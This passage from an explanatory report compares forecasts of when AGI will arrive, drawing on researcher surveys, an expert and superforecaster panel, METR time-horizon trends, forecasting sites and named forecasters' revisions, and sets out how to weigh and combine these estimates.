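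Interpolating between points on the average curves gives a rough chance of about 35% for tasks and 11% for occupations by 2039, the end of the period that Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors had in mind. The curve for tasks reaches 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047, while the curve for occupations reaches 10% in 2037 and 20% in 2051. Adamczewski's combined estimate, which treats the two questions as one and uses the median respondent instead of the average, doesn't reach 20% until 2048 or 50% until 2073.

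Respondents also underestimated how much they disagreed. Their forecasts varied widely, but when Grace and colleagues asked them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, only 10% said "a lot".

### Who answered, and whether newer answers exist

The 15% response rate could bias the results if people who expect AGI soon are more willing to answer. Grace (2025) argues in *FAQ* that this bias is probably small. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who started the survey reached the end. A comparable survey of AI researchers had a 4% response rate.

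One known bias makes the dates slightly too late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest, but were 84% as likely as average to respond. The effect on the overall date is small because the difference in response was small.

A bigger problem is that the answers are old. Grace wrote in October 2025 that the team had run another round in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon", but the team's blog, AI Impacts, still listed none in May 2026. The published results therefore describe opinion from before AI agents could do much useful work. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, while OpenAI's deadline for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

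### The 2026 expert panel

The most recent large set of forecasts comes from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The panel also includes members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments and are usually not AI specialists. The institute asked about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The respondents included 264 experts and superforecasters who had also completed the first survey in 2025.

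Under the institute's demanding definition, AI that outperformed 90th-percentile accountants, programmers and lawyers but not therapists wouldn't count as AGI. A footnote in the institute's summary instead describes the milestone as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is a higher standard but allows some exceptions.

The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, their median date was 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

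The experts' answers imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance by about 2057. Both estimates come from multiplying the medians of separate answers, which can give misleading results.

| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2039, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| B | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| C | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Median | 80% | 25% | 12.5% |

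Multiplying the two medians gives 20%, but the median of the experts' overall chances is 12.5%. If B and C exchanged their answers in the third column, the overall chances would be 47.5%, 20% and 5%, and their median would match the 20% from multiplying. Multiplying medians works well when the people who think AGI is more likely also expect it sooner. That seems plausible for real experts, so 20% is probably not far off.

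Members of the panel are also predicting what the panel will say, which can differ from what they believe about AI. The institute had asked what share of the panel would later choose a particular scenario, but its first report mistakenly presented the answers as the scenario's probability, as the blogger titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A forecaster could be sure that progress won't be rapid and still expect a fifth of the panel to say it was. The institute corrected its report, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The 2026 question asks for a probability, so it avoids this mistake, but the answers still depend on how quickly respondents expect the panel to agree.

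Answers to another question in the same survey suggest that the definition makes the dates later. The institute asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that it would be comparable to agriculture and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. The total, 35%, is well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Averages are more sensitive than medians to a few high answers, which could explain some of the difference. But some experts probably expect AI to transform society before it beats good professionals in every desk job.

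Superforecasters now expect AGI sooner than they did in a 2022 forecasting tournament, but they are hardly more confident that it will arrive this century. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, in 2022 they gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and about 74% by 2100. The 2026 answers, which use a different definition, imply a chance of about 40% by 2047, roughly double the earlier figure for mid-century.

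The panel's forecasts of time horizons help explain why its AGI dates are still so late. In April, the longest 80% time horizon that METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. That increase takes 2.4 doublings, so the experts' date implies a doubling every 18 to 23 months and the superforecasters' date implies one every 8 to 13 months. In METR's data at the time, the horizon was doubling about every four months, and the November results show no slowdown. The panel therefore forecast a sharp slowdown that hasn't happened, and anyone who expected it would also have given a later date for AGI.

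### Whether research could speed up threefold

In 2025, METR and the same institute ran a pilot survey on whether automated research could compress years of progress into months. They asked 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and 10 superforecasters, whether effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If effective compute grew tenfold a year over those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years to meet this test.

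| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

METR concluded that seeing AI succeed at month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups. However, only the superforecasters' median moved. The experts may have already expected AI to manage such projects, or may have thought other obstacles mattered more. With eight people, the median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth answers, so one person changing their mind could move it several points.

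The two groups disagreed more about what a threefold acceleration would do. The experts generally took it to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split. For extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median probabilities were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but didn't close the gap.

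METR calls the results only suggestive and says its experts aren't representative of the field. It later found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but this doesn't settle the question because the pilot's threshold is threefold growth sustained for two years. Those two years must end before 2029, so they would have to begin by about January 2027.

Grace and colleagues asked a larger group of about 300 respondents to judge the argument that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median had also been the same in 2016 and 2022, although by 2023 respondents expected high-level machine intelligence much sooner. Their views on what would follow such a system seem largely separate from their views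 on when it will arrive.

### Forecasting sites, volunteers and lab staff

People who choose to forecast AI tend to give earlier dates. Metaculus is a website where volunteers make forecasts and build up a track record. The stricter of its two long-running questions about AGI requires a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and score highly on set tests of knowledge and programming. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on thresholds like these have shifted from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even when the thresholds include robotics.

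Most of the stricter question's milestone is easier to reach than the institute's, because a system could pass all the tests and still do much of a lawyer's or manager's job badly. The model car test is an exception, since the institute's definition excludes physical work. Sarma and colleagues also place prediction markets' central estimates in the 2030s, as of early 2026. Market prices are a weak guide to distant dates, because a trader who bets on 2045 must wait about two decades to be paid.

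*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes another survey of volunteers, which 421 people answered between November 2024 and January 2025. Their median date for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That is 17 years earlier than the AI researchers' date for every task. Some of the difference arises because the researchers' date also covers physical work, and some because the volunteers answered after an extra year of AI progress. People who answer an AI forecasting survey out of interest are also more likely than a typical researcher to think that AGI is near.

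Staff at the labs are even less typical. In *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that 91% of the employees who responded to a survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Both groups were polled in August and largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they disagree mostly about how fast it will improve.

Anthropic's staff have seen more of that improvement than the public has, including in models the company hasn't released. They also chose to work there, and many gain financially if AI advances quickly. The 91% is a share of people rather than a probability estimate, so an employee who thought the chance was 55% could have answered the same way as one who was certain. A Nobel-level discovery is also a much narrower milestone than AGI, since a system could make one in chemistry and still be unable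 to run a small office.

### The forecasts side by side

In the last column, "about" marks a figure estimated from a forecast's published points. A median before 2039 means the chance by then is above 50%.

| Source | Date asked | Milestone | Median date | Chance by 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* | 2022 | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | Between 2050 and 2100 | Between 1% and 20.5% |
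| Grace and colleagues, tasks | October 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 | About 35% |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 | About 11% |
| Adamczewski, both questions combined | October 2023 | Either of the above | 2073 | Below 20% |
| Dean and Lifland | November 2024 to January 2025 | AI better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 | Above 50% |
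| Metaculus, reported by Sarma and colleagues | 2025 | A set of tests, including robotics | Around 2030 | Above 50% |
| METR pilot | 2025 | Progress three times as fast for two years, before 2029 | Not asked | Not asked (by 2029, experts 20%, superforecasters 8%) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April and May 2026 | AI that beats professionals in all non-physical jobs | 2050 if before 2100, about 2057 overall | About 20% |
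| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April and May 2026 | The same | 2047 if before 2100 | Not given |
| Anthropic's staff | August 2026 | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery | Not given (91% of staff expect it by 2030) | Not given |

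## How to weigh the estimates

The surveys' figures for 2039 range from about 11% to more than 50%, and the trend models mostly give earlier dates than the surveys. Checking how past forecasts turned out helps somewhat in choosing between these estimates.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a measurement of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the growth the median expert expected by December had already happened.

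Later models have probably gone well past those forecasts. In November, METR estimated GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week. If that is a 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter as usual, the 80% horizon is now roughly 7 to 10 hours. METR changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is rough.

Forecasters made a similar mistake in a 2022 tournament of 169 superforecasters and specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. Four of these were about AI's results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. On average, specialists had given the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.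 The same advances in language models drove all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones.

The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual answers, but it didn't beat the rule either. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which favors such a rule.

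### Forecasts that expected too much

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified reached 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, grew slightly faster than predicted.

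The 65% depends on how the graders averaged the results. They averaged over categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%. In August the AI Futures Project, which was grading its own predictions, raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. It had dropped some of the 2025 predictions by then, so part of the rise may come from the change in what it graded.

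Several of the scenario's figures for 2026 can now be compared with what happened. The time horizon in the table comes from the model behind the scenario, run at the scenario's speed.

| Measure | Predicted for 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $55 billion | $68 billion (Anthropic) |
| Leading company's valuation | $2.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion (Anthropic) |
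| Speed-up of software research from AI | 1.9 times | 2 to 3 times (Cotra's estimate for Anthropic) |
| 80% time horizon | Three working weeks, or 120 hours | Roughly 7 to 10 hours |

The scenario's largest miss is the time horizon. Even if time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as they have recently, AI would need another 13 to 15 months to reach 120 hours. In February, the AI Futures Project had found that time horizons were growing almost exactly as fast as this model predicted, but the model also predicted a sharp acceleration during 2026 that didn't happen. The panel's forecast was closer, too low by a factor of two to three, but it was made only eight months ahead, compared with twenty for the scenario.

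The 421 volunteers in Dean and Lifland's survey predicted benchmark scores fairly well. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, they expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and the best model got 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low on a hacking benchmark (62%, against an actual 82%) and too high on SWE-bench Verified (88%, against 81%).

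Their forecasts of AI's effects on the world were less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The starting figure in the survey was out of date, but tripling the correct one would still have given only $19 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

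In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, roughly projected that AI revenue would reach an annual rate of about $100 billion. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) found revenue well behind that projection, at about $60 billion by the most generous count. A few months later Anthropic alone had passed $60 billion, so his projection seems to have been too early rather than wrong about the scale. Company predictions have also tended to be too early, as Amodei's forecast about code was.

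Some forecasters publish a tally of how their predictions turned out. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, counts 33 of its 69 graded predictions as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That record is hard to interpret without the probabilities assigned to the predictions, because a forecaster who makes bold predictions should expect many to fail. Kokotajlo's best-known success is a 2021 essay describing the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* remarks that a reader who missed the date could take the essay for a somewhat garbled history. The essay is impressive, but people remember it because it turned out well, and many forgotten essays from 2021 presumably did not.

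### Accuracy now and accuracy about 2039

Forecasters' accuracy so far gives little basis for weighting some estimates more than others. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their views on long-term risks. Among the 421 volunteers, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

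One reason, Epoch AI suggests, is that two people can expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about how close those scores bring AI to doing real jobs. It gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. Scoring their benchmark forecasts would not settle that disagreement. The scored questions mostly test whether forecasters can predict measured capability a few years ahead, and people who extend trends have done better at that, provided they don't assume the trends will speed up.

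### How named forecasters moved

Survey results can change because different people answer, so it helps to follow the same individuals over time. The table gives median dates for AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The April 2026 dates apply the shift of about a year and a half that the AI Futures Project announced that month.

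| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo had already made his biggest change by 2021. His estimate was roughly 2070 in 2018, and during 2020 he moved it to 2050 and then 2030. In 2025 he moved it to a later date, partly because of an argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work. Lifland also moved his estimate to a later date that year, after correcting errors in the group's model and after METR's trial found that AI slowed developers down.

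Newspapers exaggerated the delay by comparing 2027, which had been the forecasters' most likely year, with their new median. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, the median falls after the most likely year, so the two would differ even if the forecasters hadn't changed their minds.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts forecasts from 13 people, the Metaculus community and FutureSearch itself. Most moved their forecasts to earlier dates between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier, while several others, including Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, moved theirs later. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their forecast chose an earlier date. The chart leaves out anyone who hadn't published at least two precise forecasts, and it treats somewhat different definitions of AGI as the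 same.

Ryan Greenblatt also lengthened his timeline and then shortened it. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he roughly halved his probability that AI would fully automate AI research within three years. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he then raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, recorded a video on why experts' timelines had grown longer, but found that they had shortened again by the time he published it.

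Cotra may have overcorrected. In January, she forecast a 24-hour time horizon for software by the end of 2026. By March, she found her January software forecasts, including this one, "much too conservative" and expected more than 100 hours, according to AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* (2026). With a few weeks of the year left, METR's figure is about 40 hours, between her two forecasts.

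### What predictable revisions imply

If forecasters keep moving in the same direction, it is tempting to move further than they have. The rule behind this idea is that a forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later:

p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₂

Here p is today's probability, q is the chance that new evidence will raise it to p₁, and p₂ is the value it will fall to otherwise. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2039 a 30% chance, but thinks there is a 70% chance that their estimate will rise to 40% next year and a 30% chance that it will fall to 20%. The weighted average is 34%, so they should say 34% now. The FutureSearch chart's author had a feeling about which way the next revision would go, and by this rule should already have moved the estimate in that direction.

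The rule allows revisions to have a predictable direction. A forecaster whose estimate is 30% can, without contradiction, expect a 70% chance of raising it to 33%, as long as the alternative is a larger drop, to 23%. A series of small revisions toward earlier dates is therefore compatible with good forecasting.

Dates are less informative than probabilities, because a median date can move even when forecasters have learned nothing new. Sarma and colleagues describe a "moving horizon", in which people tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked, though the evidence comes from a small set of old predictions. This pattern can be reasonable. Someone who gives AGI a 3.4% chance in each coming year will always have a median 20 years away, so the median date moves a year later with each year that passes without AGI.

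The long-run revisions suggest that forecasters reacted too slowly. The Metaculus median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, and Lifland's median moved by more than 25 years. The reversals since the start of 2025 look more like overreaction to the newest models. Extending the trend of 2023 and 2024 would have predicted the wrong direction for 2025. Averaging a forecaster's last few dates is safer than extrapolating from the latest change.

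### Why forecasters disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the forecasts are for different milestones. A reader can partly correct for this by converting the forecasts to a common milestone, but other causes of disagreement are harder to adjust for.

The wording of a question can affect the answers. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what share of its panel would later choose each as the best match for what had happened. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. One critic objected that calling this scenario "slow", and offering nothing slower, would lead people to expect too much progress.

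A co-author of the institute's report replied that the slow scenario would still be the best match for anyone who expected less progress, and agreed that the report should make this clear. He added that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. His reply clarifies how to interpret an answer, but the descriptions may still have influenced people. Respondents who disagree about whether a scenario has already happened are also effectively answering different questions.

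The institute itself found a much larger effect in a 2023 survey. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The co-author regards this as a problem with measuring very small probabilities, so it probably matters less for a forecast of 20% or 50%.

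The estimates also depend on who chooses to give them. AI Digest recruited most of the 421 volunteers for its survey through its newsletter and posts on X. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. People who think AI is overrated rarely subscribe to newsletters about it and are also unlikely to spend months building a timeline model.

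AI companies' spending provides less independent support for their forecasts than it seems to, even though they will lose a great deal if they are wrong. Sarma and colleagues point out that the biggest investors are often the companies with the boldest forecasts, so the forecasts and the spending reinforce each other. A company may also invest mainly because it fears that a rival will succeed first. The AI Futures Project still gives a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expect an automated coder soon. If none of them expected one by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one will arrive by then.

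Finally, many forecasters use the same few data series. In April the AI Futures Project called METR's time horizon the best single piece of evidence on coding automation, and Cotra bases her yearly forecasts partly on METR's measurements. Forecasters also influence one another. Kokotajlo's estimate of coding uplift draws on a private estimate by Greenblatt, and Lifland thinks he shortened his timelines in 2024 partly because he was spending time with people who had shorter ones.

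Agreement among such people is worth less than it seems. If n forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasts:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of any two forecasts have a correlation of 0.6, ten forecasts are worth about 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred only about 1.7. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI timelines, but if METR's tasks are a poor guide to real work, most of the trend-based forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.

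### Combining the forecasts

A reader who wants a single probability can combine the forecasts in five steps:

1. Choose one milestone and one date.
2. Convert every forecast to that milestone and date.
3. Group the forecasts that rely on the same evidence, and take one figure for each group.
4. Give each group a weight, and average.
5. Change the weights and the conversions to see how far the answer moves.

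Suppose we want the probability that AI will beat professionals in all non-physical jobs by the end of 2039. The panel's answers already concern this milestone and imply about 20%. The modellers' forecasts have to be converted. Halstead, for example, gives an 80% chance of an automated coder by January 2035. If the broader milestone then had a 75% chance of following by the end of 2039, the converted figure would be 60% (0.8 × 0.75), plus a little for the chance that the coder arrives after January 2035 and the milestone still follows in time. Since the AI Futures Project's dates assume no slowdown, anyone who expects one should lower the figure further.

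The remaining figures are illustrative. Suppose a broad panel gives 20% by 2039 and a group of trend-based modellers gives 80% after conversion. Weighting the two equally produces 50%. Weighting the panel three times as heavily produces 35% (0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80%).

Skipping the third step would distort the result. If four modellers used the same data and each of their estimates were counted separately alongside the panel's, the average would be 68%. That is 18 points above the equal-weight answer, and the difference would come only from the number of published models.

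The table tests both the weights and the conversion.

| Weight on panel : modellers | If the modellers say 80% | If the modellers say 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 : 1 | 35% | 30% |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 1 : 3 | 65% | 50% |

The combined estimate ranges from 30% to 65%, so quoting it to the nearest percentage point would be false precision. The conversion affects it as much as a moderate change in the weights does. With equal weights, reducing the modellers' figure from 80% to 60% lowers the combined estimate by ten percentage points, about the same as moving a sixth of the total weight from the modellers to the panel.

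The method of averaging matters less here. Some forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds. With three-to-one weights for the panel, that gives 33% instead of 35%. The choice of method makes a big difference only when a forecast is close to 0% or 100%. For example, the ordinary average of 1% and 50% is 25.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%.

Past accuracy doesn't justify weighting some estimates much more heavily than others. Broad panels have underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks, while the most detailed scenario projected too much progress, especially where it assumed that growth would accelerate. Neither has a track record of predicting how progress on benchmarks translates to automating whole jobs.

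The panel's 20% is also somewhat out of date, because its members answered before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem and before METR's November results. In 2025, a quarter of the panel's experts gave AI no more than a 30% chance of solving such a problem by 2040, Sarma and colleagues report. But the panel changes its mind slowly. Over the nine months to spring 2026, the experts' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If the panel would now say 30%, the equal-weight answer would rise from 50% to 55%.
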